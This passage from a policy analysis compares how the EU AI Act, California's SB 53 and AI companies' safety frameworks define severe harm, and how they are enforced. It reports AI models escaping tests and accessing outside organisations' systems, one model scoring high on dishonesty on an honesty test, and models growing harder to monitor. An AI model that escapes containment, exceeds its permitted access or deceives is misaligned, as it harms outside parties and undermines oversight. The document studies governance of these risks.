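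These objections are weak evidence against the open definition. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk, and it is the only one xAI accepted. Google's complaints were mostly about other things. Kaplan's statement fits the criticism best, but he didn't identify which provisions were uncertain. A company that refuses to sign still faces the uncertainty, since Article 55 applies anyway and the company must show compliance another way.

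Other companies complained that the Act as a whole was unclear. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, criticised unclear and overlapping EU rules and asked for a two-year pause. Mistral still signed the Code within weeks.

Evidence on compliance after signing is thin, but vague wording cannot explain all the failures so far. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had to approach providers that had not published summaries of their training data. That duty is among the most concrete in the Act and has an official template. Soares also reports that Brussels admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. That failure, however, concerns the Act's separate definition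 of a serious incident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began enforcement with an evaluation unit of 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The regulation on model evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. This was a week after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

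The 24 August requests for information covered security against threats to the models, independent external testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that those with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative, and infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

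The Commission sharpened its tone on 11 September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By October the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

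In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, but the Commission replied that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a fine under these rules.

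The main legal dispute so far is whether the Act applies to the break-ins, not how serious they were. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' tests. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and doesn't clearly fit an accidental escape. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". People familiar with the planned investigations suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to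 assess risk during internal research.

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in was below a reporting threshold. The size of the damage has not stopped the European regulator from asking questions, but a company may still escape liability if the exemption applies. A broad definition of harm is of little use to a regulator if the event is outside the law's scope.

These cases also do little to clarify the least certain parts of the definition. Cyber offence and loss of control are both on the Code's mandatory list, so a model that breaks out of a test and into another company's systems is a very clear example of a systemic risk. A first case about discrimination or hallucinations would be a much harder test of the definition.

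### High-risk systems and their exemption

The Act has a separate category for "high-risk" AI systems, based on how AI is used rather than on a model's general abilities. It covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of uses that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Lawmakers added an exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

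The exemption covers only systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Software that copies dates from job applications into a spreadsheet would probably be exempt, while software that scores applicants on their personality would not. A tool that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify because it seems preparatory, but a recruiter with 600 applications may read only the summaries.

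The provider makes this judgment itself and must document it. A regulator may see the reasoning only after the system is in use, which gives companies an incentive to downplay their products.

An early study suggests that many companies would struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps businesses adopt AI, examined 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40 percent. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been between 18 and 58 percent. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

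These figures are out of date because appliedAI worked from a draft, before lawmakers agreed on the exemption in its present form. The 106 systems were also not a random sample of European business. The study is still relevant because the high-risk category relied on a list of uses, and a list can be as hard to apply as an open definition if its entries are broad. "Employment", for example, covers everything from dismissing staff to booking meeting rooms.

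The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but at the end of July the Commission's announcement still listed them as a draft. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has also postponed the high-risk rules. Most will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so there is no evidence on whether the exemption is workable or how often companies abuse it.

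### Unforeseen risks and unclear duties

The best argument for an open definition is that lawmakers are bad at predicting what will go wrong. The EU finished its Act in 2024, two years before AI agents began breaking out of tests and into other companies' systems. In November 2026 the Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, without needing an amendment to the Act. If California wanted SB 53 to cover the $600 million grid attack regardless of the risk of further damage, its legislature would have to change the threshold, and by then the next problem might be a different one.

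An open definition also removes some of the incentive to design around a list. If the law names four crimes, a company has little legal reason to test its model for a fifth. Under the EU Act, the company has to consider whether the fifth might be a systemic risk, knowing that the Commission may decide it is.

Companies can fairly reply that they cannot tell when they have done enough. A provider that has assessed the four mandatory risks and three others cannot confirm that it hasn't missed an eighth, and the maximum fine is at least €15 million. Hacker and colleagues want a broader definition, but they warn that treating systemic risk as something "you know when you see it" offers little practical guidance. They also cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on how experts from different fields can identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them.

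Such uncertainty can make safety work worse. A cautious company might write a few pages on each of 40 possible risks to show that it had overlooked nothing, when testing two of them properly would do more good. Another might assess only the four and wait for the Commission to complain. Hacker and colleagues also report a democratic concern that vague terms hand political choices to regulators and companies without a clear mandate.

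The Code addresses part of this complaint by giving companies a definite minimum. Whether the rest of the complaint holds depends on how the Commission treats a risk outside the four. If it announced that it considered large-scale discrimination a systemic risk and gave providers six months to assess it, the open wording would be only a small burden. If it instead fined a provider for missing that risk last year, every other signatory would have reason to start writing the 40 short reports.

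## How company safety frameworks define severe harm

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company's own wording helps determine what California can enforce. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised governments that they would set risk thresholds and act when a model crossed them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group The Midas Project. Each company chose its own definition of severe harm, and some set a far higher threshold than the law does.

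### Company thresholds beside the law's

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous models, defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is about 40 times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, and the dollar figure is at least 200 times the law's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, uses much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

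Even the newer document doesn't quite match the statute, because OpenAI's figure counts only deaths. A chemical release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would pass the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter much, since OpenAI gives the figure only as one example of severe harm, and no company can change the statutory definition that governs duties such as incident reporting.

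xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrated on risks of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. That casualty threshold was about twice the law's and left out injuries. On likelihood, xAI's bar may have been lower, since "foreseeable and non-trivial" risks were enough, while SB 53 requires "foreseeable and material" ones. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published the day before SB 53 took effect, avoided any mismatch by including catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), describes its subject more loosely as "significant risks".

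| Document | People harmed | Financial damage | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and four named crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
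| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025), malicious use only | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damages | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies mainly on what a model can do. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025).

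Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes them, but the company mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

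Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, listed thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, much like OpenAI's later definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research but left cyber operations under study, so a model could have become very good at hacking without crossing a threshold. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with external review.

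Companies usually tie safeguards to capability thresholds instead of predicted losses, so a high bar for severe harm is less permissive than it looks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" cyber capability if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whether or not the company predicts that any single attack will cost $200 billion. The bar matters more when OpenAI chooses which categories to track, because a risk that could never cause severe harm gets no thresholds.

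### When a promise becomes a duty

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" a list of subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the mitigations it applies. The statute leaves both to the company, so the state must usually rely on the company's own text to prove a breach.

Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 65 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and each releases it after experts have spent 50 hours trying to break its safeguards. The first company's framework requires 200 hours of this testing for any model that scores above 60 percent, while the second's requires "appropriate" testing. Although both companies did the same amount of testing, only the first has clearly breached its framework, and it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

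OpenAI's two frameworks contain a real example of the same difference. The Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Frontier Governance Framework describes Tier 3 in almost the same words. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer Frontier Governance Framework requires no particular safeguard for Tier 3. In it, OpenAI promises only to match its measures to the model's capability and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the levels OpenAI itself considers "acceptable".

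OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, although it adds that this document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices. If a court accepted that choice, the state could enforce the general promise but probably not the halt. OpenAI explains that it keeps both documents because the Preparedness Framework goes beyond legal requirements in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. A company might well set itself stricter goals if missing them didn't break the law.

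Anthropic had already made a similar split by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy and reports that it defines tiers of risk without binding mitigations. The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, so this is a critic's description. Still, both companies kept their more detailed commitments out of the document they wrote for the law, as one would expect if the duty to comply discouraged precision.

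### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to follow a framework led to a public dispute within six weeks of taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

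The disagreement arises from two neighbouring columns in a table. One lists the safeguards for High cyber capability, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and adds no further condition. The other describes the risks, including the risk that a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

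OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

OpenAI's reading is possible, because safeguards should address the risk beside them in the table, and a model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to defeat the company's controls. But the framework includes that condition in the description of the risk and not in the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that two other outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

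A second table in the framework is also hard to interpret. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". OpenAI could argue that the whole entry applies only to autonomous models. Read literally, however, the entry's only condition is High or Critical capability, and OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as meeting it.

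Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results. The card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This progress is some evidence of autonomy, but it is well short of carrying out a severe attack alone.

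OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For long-range autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated cybersecurity, the model might have needed the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's reading of the framework. The framework didn't specify which approach to use for autonomy, so this gap mattered as much as the ambiguous table.

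If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that they were in place. It was monitoring internal use of the model, but wrote that the monitoring happened only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The state would also have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, that the model was above the computing threshold, and that its internal deployment was large-scale. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

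SB 53 does not specify how a court should read an unclear framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would give companies a reason to write clearly. If a company could defeat a claim by calling its own text ambiguous, careful drafting would only hurt it. A dispute like this one would be harder to bring under the Frontier Governance Framework, because Tier 2, its rough equivalent of High cyber capability, doesn't require any particular safeguard against misalignment.

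### A threshold that did change conduct

The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar question about the Critical threshold. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the model involved seemed to meet the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, thought the model was at that level on a plain reading of the framework.

Two weeks later OpenAI itself invoked the threshold for another model, Astra, which it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. The precise threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict its own work, even though the state might not have been able to enforce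 it. But OpenAI paused only some of the work, whereas the framework requires it to "halt further development". The framework is also unclear about when the halt ends, because "until we have specified safeguards" could mean that writing the new standard is enough, before anyone has built the safeguards.

OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules because of the break-ins, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

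### How far the law limits vagueness

SB 53 contains several checks on empty frameworks. The first is its list of subjects that a framework must cover. A California State Assembly committee added capability thresholds to the bill's list, so a framework without them would breach the law, however carefully the company followed it. The requirement is easy to satisfy, though. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyber offence and describes how the company assesses them, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It would be difficult to prove that OpenAI had failed to make such a judgment.

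The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a company's management of it, and a large developer's compliance with its framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). This could cover promises that a company makes outside the framework the law requires. If OpenAI falsely said that it had halted work on a Critical model, the statement could be unlawful whichever document contained the promise to halt. The prohibition exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake about an unclear threshold may be exempt. A vague promise is also hard to prove false. "We apply appropriate safeguards," for example, is misleading only if the safeguards were plainly inadequate.

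Publicity is another check. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. This makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed, but doesn't prohibit it from doing so. A company could replace a promise of 200 hours of testing with "appropriate testing", explain that the old figure was too rigid, and still comply with SB 53.

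These checks work well against silence and lies, but much less well against careful vagueness. Still, fines may give companies only a modest incentive to be vague. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than two millionths of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher gives as $730 billion. An investigation could matter more, since it would bring bad publicity and might expose internal documents.

Johnston told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He argued that a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers this flexibility arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. Both views can be right, since flexible rules let companies replace a bad test quickly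 but also drop a good one that has become inconvenient.

### What companies have changed since 2025

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. The company said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks most closely to a list for further research. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and it also had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

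That revision was partly a retreat, but OpenAI also made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own and paid more attention to the dangers of using misaligned models internally. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". It criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

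Anthropic is the clearest example of a company weakening a commitment. In its earlier policy, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause, according to Gallagher. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

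Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as another reason that the old framework created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting otherwise could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His account suggests a different problem with precise promises: a company may keep to the wording but become less honest about whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

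After readers pointed out unclear language in version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic published a clearer definition of its threshold for AI research and development on 2 April, about five weeks after releasing that version. It said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance.

xAI, by contrast, kept a precise threshold but did not apply it to one of its models. Its August 2025 framework prohibited deployment of a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. This happened before SB 53 took effect, so the company could not have breached that law. Anyone could see the discrepancy because xAI had published a number.

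A dispute over Google's "Deep Think" mode was less clear-cut. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied, and added that it had carried out further safety tests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared a week later, the group inferred that the update had run on a new model. Whichever model the update used, Google could dispute whether an increase of 53 percentage points was "material".

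Other revisions have made frameworks broader. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the April update to the company's framework as more rigorous and covering more types of risk. Google DeepMind added a set of earlier warning levels the same month. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the change an improvement overall but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgment.

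*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent testing organisation METR, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's policy had none. The count dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's change.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, 13 months after dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. European law is probably the reason, since manipulation is on the Code of Practice's mandatory list. The company still calls its approach "exploratory", sets no capability tiers for manipulation, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

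## What legal theory predicts about precise and open definitions

A company that promises 200 hours of safety testing in its framework is easier to penalise than one that promises "appropriate" testing. Legislators also choose between precise and open wording. They can write a rule, which fixes in advance what the law requires, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. Or they can write a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, and leave a court to decide afterwards what the driver should have done. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is a leading economic account of this choice.

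Precision is different from breadth. "Any unauthorised access to another company's computers" is broad but fairly precise, since it covers thousands of events and leaves few doubtful cases. SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties is narrow but hard to apply. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also separates how much detail a law contains from when that detail is added. The theories below mostly concern precision and timing. They are relevant to breadth because legislators often use open words to make a definition broad, as the EU did with "systemic risk".

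### When a rule is worth the cost of writing

A rule takes more work to write than a standard because the legislature or an agency must work out what the law requires before anyone acts. It then takes less work to apply, since companies, regulators and courts don't have to work this out again for each new set of facts. Rules are therefore more efficient when the same situation arises often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule they can easily look up than on a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

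Suppose a legislature would spend $2 million on studies and hearings to write a rule, but only $200,000 to write a standard. Each time the law applies, the company and the regulator together spend $10,000 under the rule or $100,000 under the standard. The rule costs $1.8 million more to write but saves $90,000 per application, so it breaks even at the 20th application. Over five applications, the rule costs $2.05 million in total and the standard costs $700,000. Over 100, the rule costs $3 million and the standard costs $10.2 million.

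These applications include lawsuits and every occasion when a company checks whether a duty applies. A catastrophe that kills 50 people may never happen, so a legislature would gain little from working out in advance how much a model must contribute to one before its developer is liable. The other duties come up often. If six companies each release four major models a year, they need 24 assessments of catastrophic risk, which is past the break-even point in the first year. If each company also has ten events a year that might be reportable, the companies must make another 60 decisions, all under a deadline.

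The theory therefore supports precise rules for evaluations and incident reports, and an open standard for liability after a catastrophe. SB 53 does almost the opposite. It uses exact figures to define a catastrophe, which is rare, but does not define "foreseeable and material", which a company has to apply in every routine assessment.

One objection is that recurrence only helps if the cases are similar, and frontier AI changes quickly. If the legislature had to rewrite its rule every year at full cost, it would need to be applied 20 times a year to justify that cost, rather than 20 times in total. With 24 assessments, the rule would barely be worth writing. An agency can usually revise a rule more cheaply than a legislature can, which favours the EU's Code of Practice and New York's rule-making office. A standard can also become cheaper to apply as courts explain it, but courts can only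 do this by deciding cases, and companies often settle first.

### How uncertainty changes the amount of care

A vague law can also change how careful companies are. Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) is usually cited for the finding that uncertainty can make people do either too much or too little. An earlier working paper, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the full model. A company that cares only about expected profit must choose its conduct before it learns where the court will draw the line.

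To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose a company can spend 10, 20 or 30 on care and pays a fixed penalty of 60 if a court finds it liable. With a clear line at 20, the company is certain to be liable if it spends 10 and certain to be safe if it spends 20 or more. With a vague line, its chance of liability is 0.9 if it spends 10, 0.5 if it spends 20 and 0.1 if it spends 30. The table shows the company's total expected cost.

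| Spending on care | Clear line at 20, every breach pursued | Vague line, every breach pursued | Vague line, one breach in five pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 + (0.9 × 60) = 64 | 10 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 60) = 20.8 |
| 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 + (0.5 × 60) = 50 | 20 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 60) = 26 |
| 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + (0.1 × 60) = 36 | 30 + (0.2 × 0.1 × 60) = 31.2 |
| Cheapest choice | 20 | 30 | 10 |

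Under the vague law, each extra 10 spent on care reduces the chance of liability by 40 percentage points. If the state pursues every breach, this saves the company 24 in expected penalties, so the extra care is worth the money. If the state pursues one breach in five, it saves only 4.8, so the company does the minimum. Vagueness can therefore cause over-compliance or under-compliance, depending on how often the state pursues breaches.

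Weak enforcement alone doesn't explain the second result. If the line is clear and the state pursues one breach in five, spending 10 would cost the company 22 on average (10 + 0.2 × 60), so it would still spend 20. The company keeps to the clear line as long as the state pursues more than one breach in six. Under the vague line, the company spends 30 if the state pursues more than about 42 percent of breaches and 10 if it pursues fewer. It never prefers to spend 20, even though the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

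Raising the penalty in proportion to the chance of escaping it, a common recommendation, only recreates the incentives of full enforcement. If the state pursues one breach in five, the penalty would rise fivefold to 300, and the company would again spend 30 on care. Calfee and Craswell show that a fixed penalty should equal the harm that a little more care would prevent, divided by the resulting fall in the chance of liability. Suppose the best level of care is 20, where another 10 of care would prevent about 10 of harm and cut the chance of liability by 0.4. The right penalty with full enforcement is then 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25. At that penalty, all three levels of care cost the company 32.5, including the expected penalty, so vagueness no longer encourages too much or too little care.

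The effect of uncertainty also depends on the penalty for a narrow breach. Calfee and Craswell find that if a company in breach pays only for the harm beyond what a compliant company would have caused, uncertainty leads only to under-compliance. A narrow breach then costs the company almost nothing, so it has little reason to leave a safety margin. The European AI Office could encourage under-compliance in the same way if it is always lenient with companies that narrowly misjudge an open definition.

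SB 53's penalties are probably too small for vagueness to make large companies over-comply. If proper safeguards cost $10 million, a maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not justify buying them, even if enforcement were certain, unless the company expected many violations or feared for its reputation. The EU's fines are large enough, but a company also has to believe that the Commission will impose them.

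The model also treats care as a single quantity that reduces both the danger and the chance of liability. In practice, a company can produce paperwork, such as dozens of short risk reports, that reduces its chance of liability without reducing the danger.

Other work makes a stronger case for clarity. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, finds that lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that it is unsurprising when large, well-advised companies accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear. In the example with full enforcement, the vague law costs the company 36, so the company would prefer a clear line at 30, even though that is stricter than the line legislators intended. But if the state pursues only one breach in five, the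 vague law costs 20.8 and the company would rather keep it.

A company's request for clearer rules may therefore be a sign that it expects enforcement. The European executives who complained about unclear AI rules in July 2025 fit this pattern, but they also asked for a two-year pause, which would have saved their companies money even if the rules had been clear.

### Poor fit and conduct just outside the line

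A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't cause the problem the law is meant to solve, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Most simple rules are both. Suppose AI companies have 100 incidents in a year, ten of which reveal a serious danger. A rule that requires a report whenever damage exceeds $1 million might cover 20 incidents, including six of the serious ones. The companies would then file 14 unnecessary reports and leave four serious incidents unreported.

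This is often an argument for standards, since a regulator who could consider all the facts might pick out the right ten. But Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from when its content is decided. A more detailed rule could also require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment, which might catch three more of the serious incidents. That rule would take more work to write and learn. Whether the extra reports matter depends on the duty. An unnecessary report might take a few hours of staff time, while an unnecessary ban on releasing a model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

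A sharp line also encourages companies to stay just outside it. In the example above, the company facing a clear line spends exactly 20. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to keep a training run just below 10^26 operations.

This kind of design works only for facts that a company controls in advance. A company cannot arrange for an accident to injure 49 people instead of 51. It can much more easily add token human oversight, or skip a test whose results would make a danger foreseeable. The casualty threshold, the most exact part of SB 53's definition, may therefore be the hardest to evade.

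Supporters of open terms argue that they deter people from designing around the law, because nobody can be sure of falling outside them. A law could cover any arrangement whose main purpose was to avoid the duty. American courts have some sympathy for this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's view that it is "not unfair to require" people who deliberately go close to the line to accept the risk of crossing it.

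But the deterrent depends on enforcement. When the state pursues only one breach in five, the company in the example does less to prevent harm under the vague law than under the clear one. Open terms also let a company exaggerate what precautions would have cost when a court later asks what was reasonable, because the company usually knows those costs better than the regulator does.

### How vague a law may be

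American courts can strike down a law that is too vague, because the Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. This void-for-vagueness doctrine is meant to give people fair notice of what the law requires and to prevent officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people stopped by the police to provide "credible and reliable" identification. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might have upheld a law that listed acceptable documents.

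According to Sohoni (2013), in *Notice and the New Deal*, courts apply the vagueness doctrine less strictly to economic regulation, to laws with civil instead of criminal penalties, and to laws that require proof of what the defendant knew or intended. They apply it more strictly to laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech.

The leading case on business regulation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village passed an ordinance requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with a fine of up to $500 for each day of violation. Flipside, a local shop, sued before the village enforced it. Testimony from the village's attorney, president and police chief showed confusion about which items needed a licence. The Court upheld the ordinance anyway, because it clearly covered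 at least some of the shop's goods.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that businesses have to plan carefully, so they can be expected to read the relevant law before they act, and that they may be able to ask a regulator what it means. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a company with a large legal department than to a shop selling pipes. SB 53's civil penalties for large developers would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge, even though the law doesn't define "foreseeable and material". New York's law is better protected because its new office can make rules, and the Court noted that administrative rules will often be enough to clarify an uncertain standard in economic regulation.

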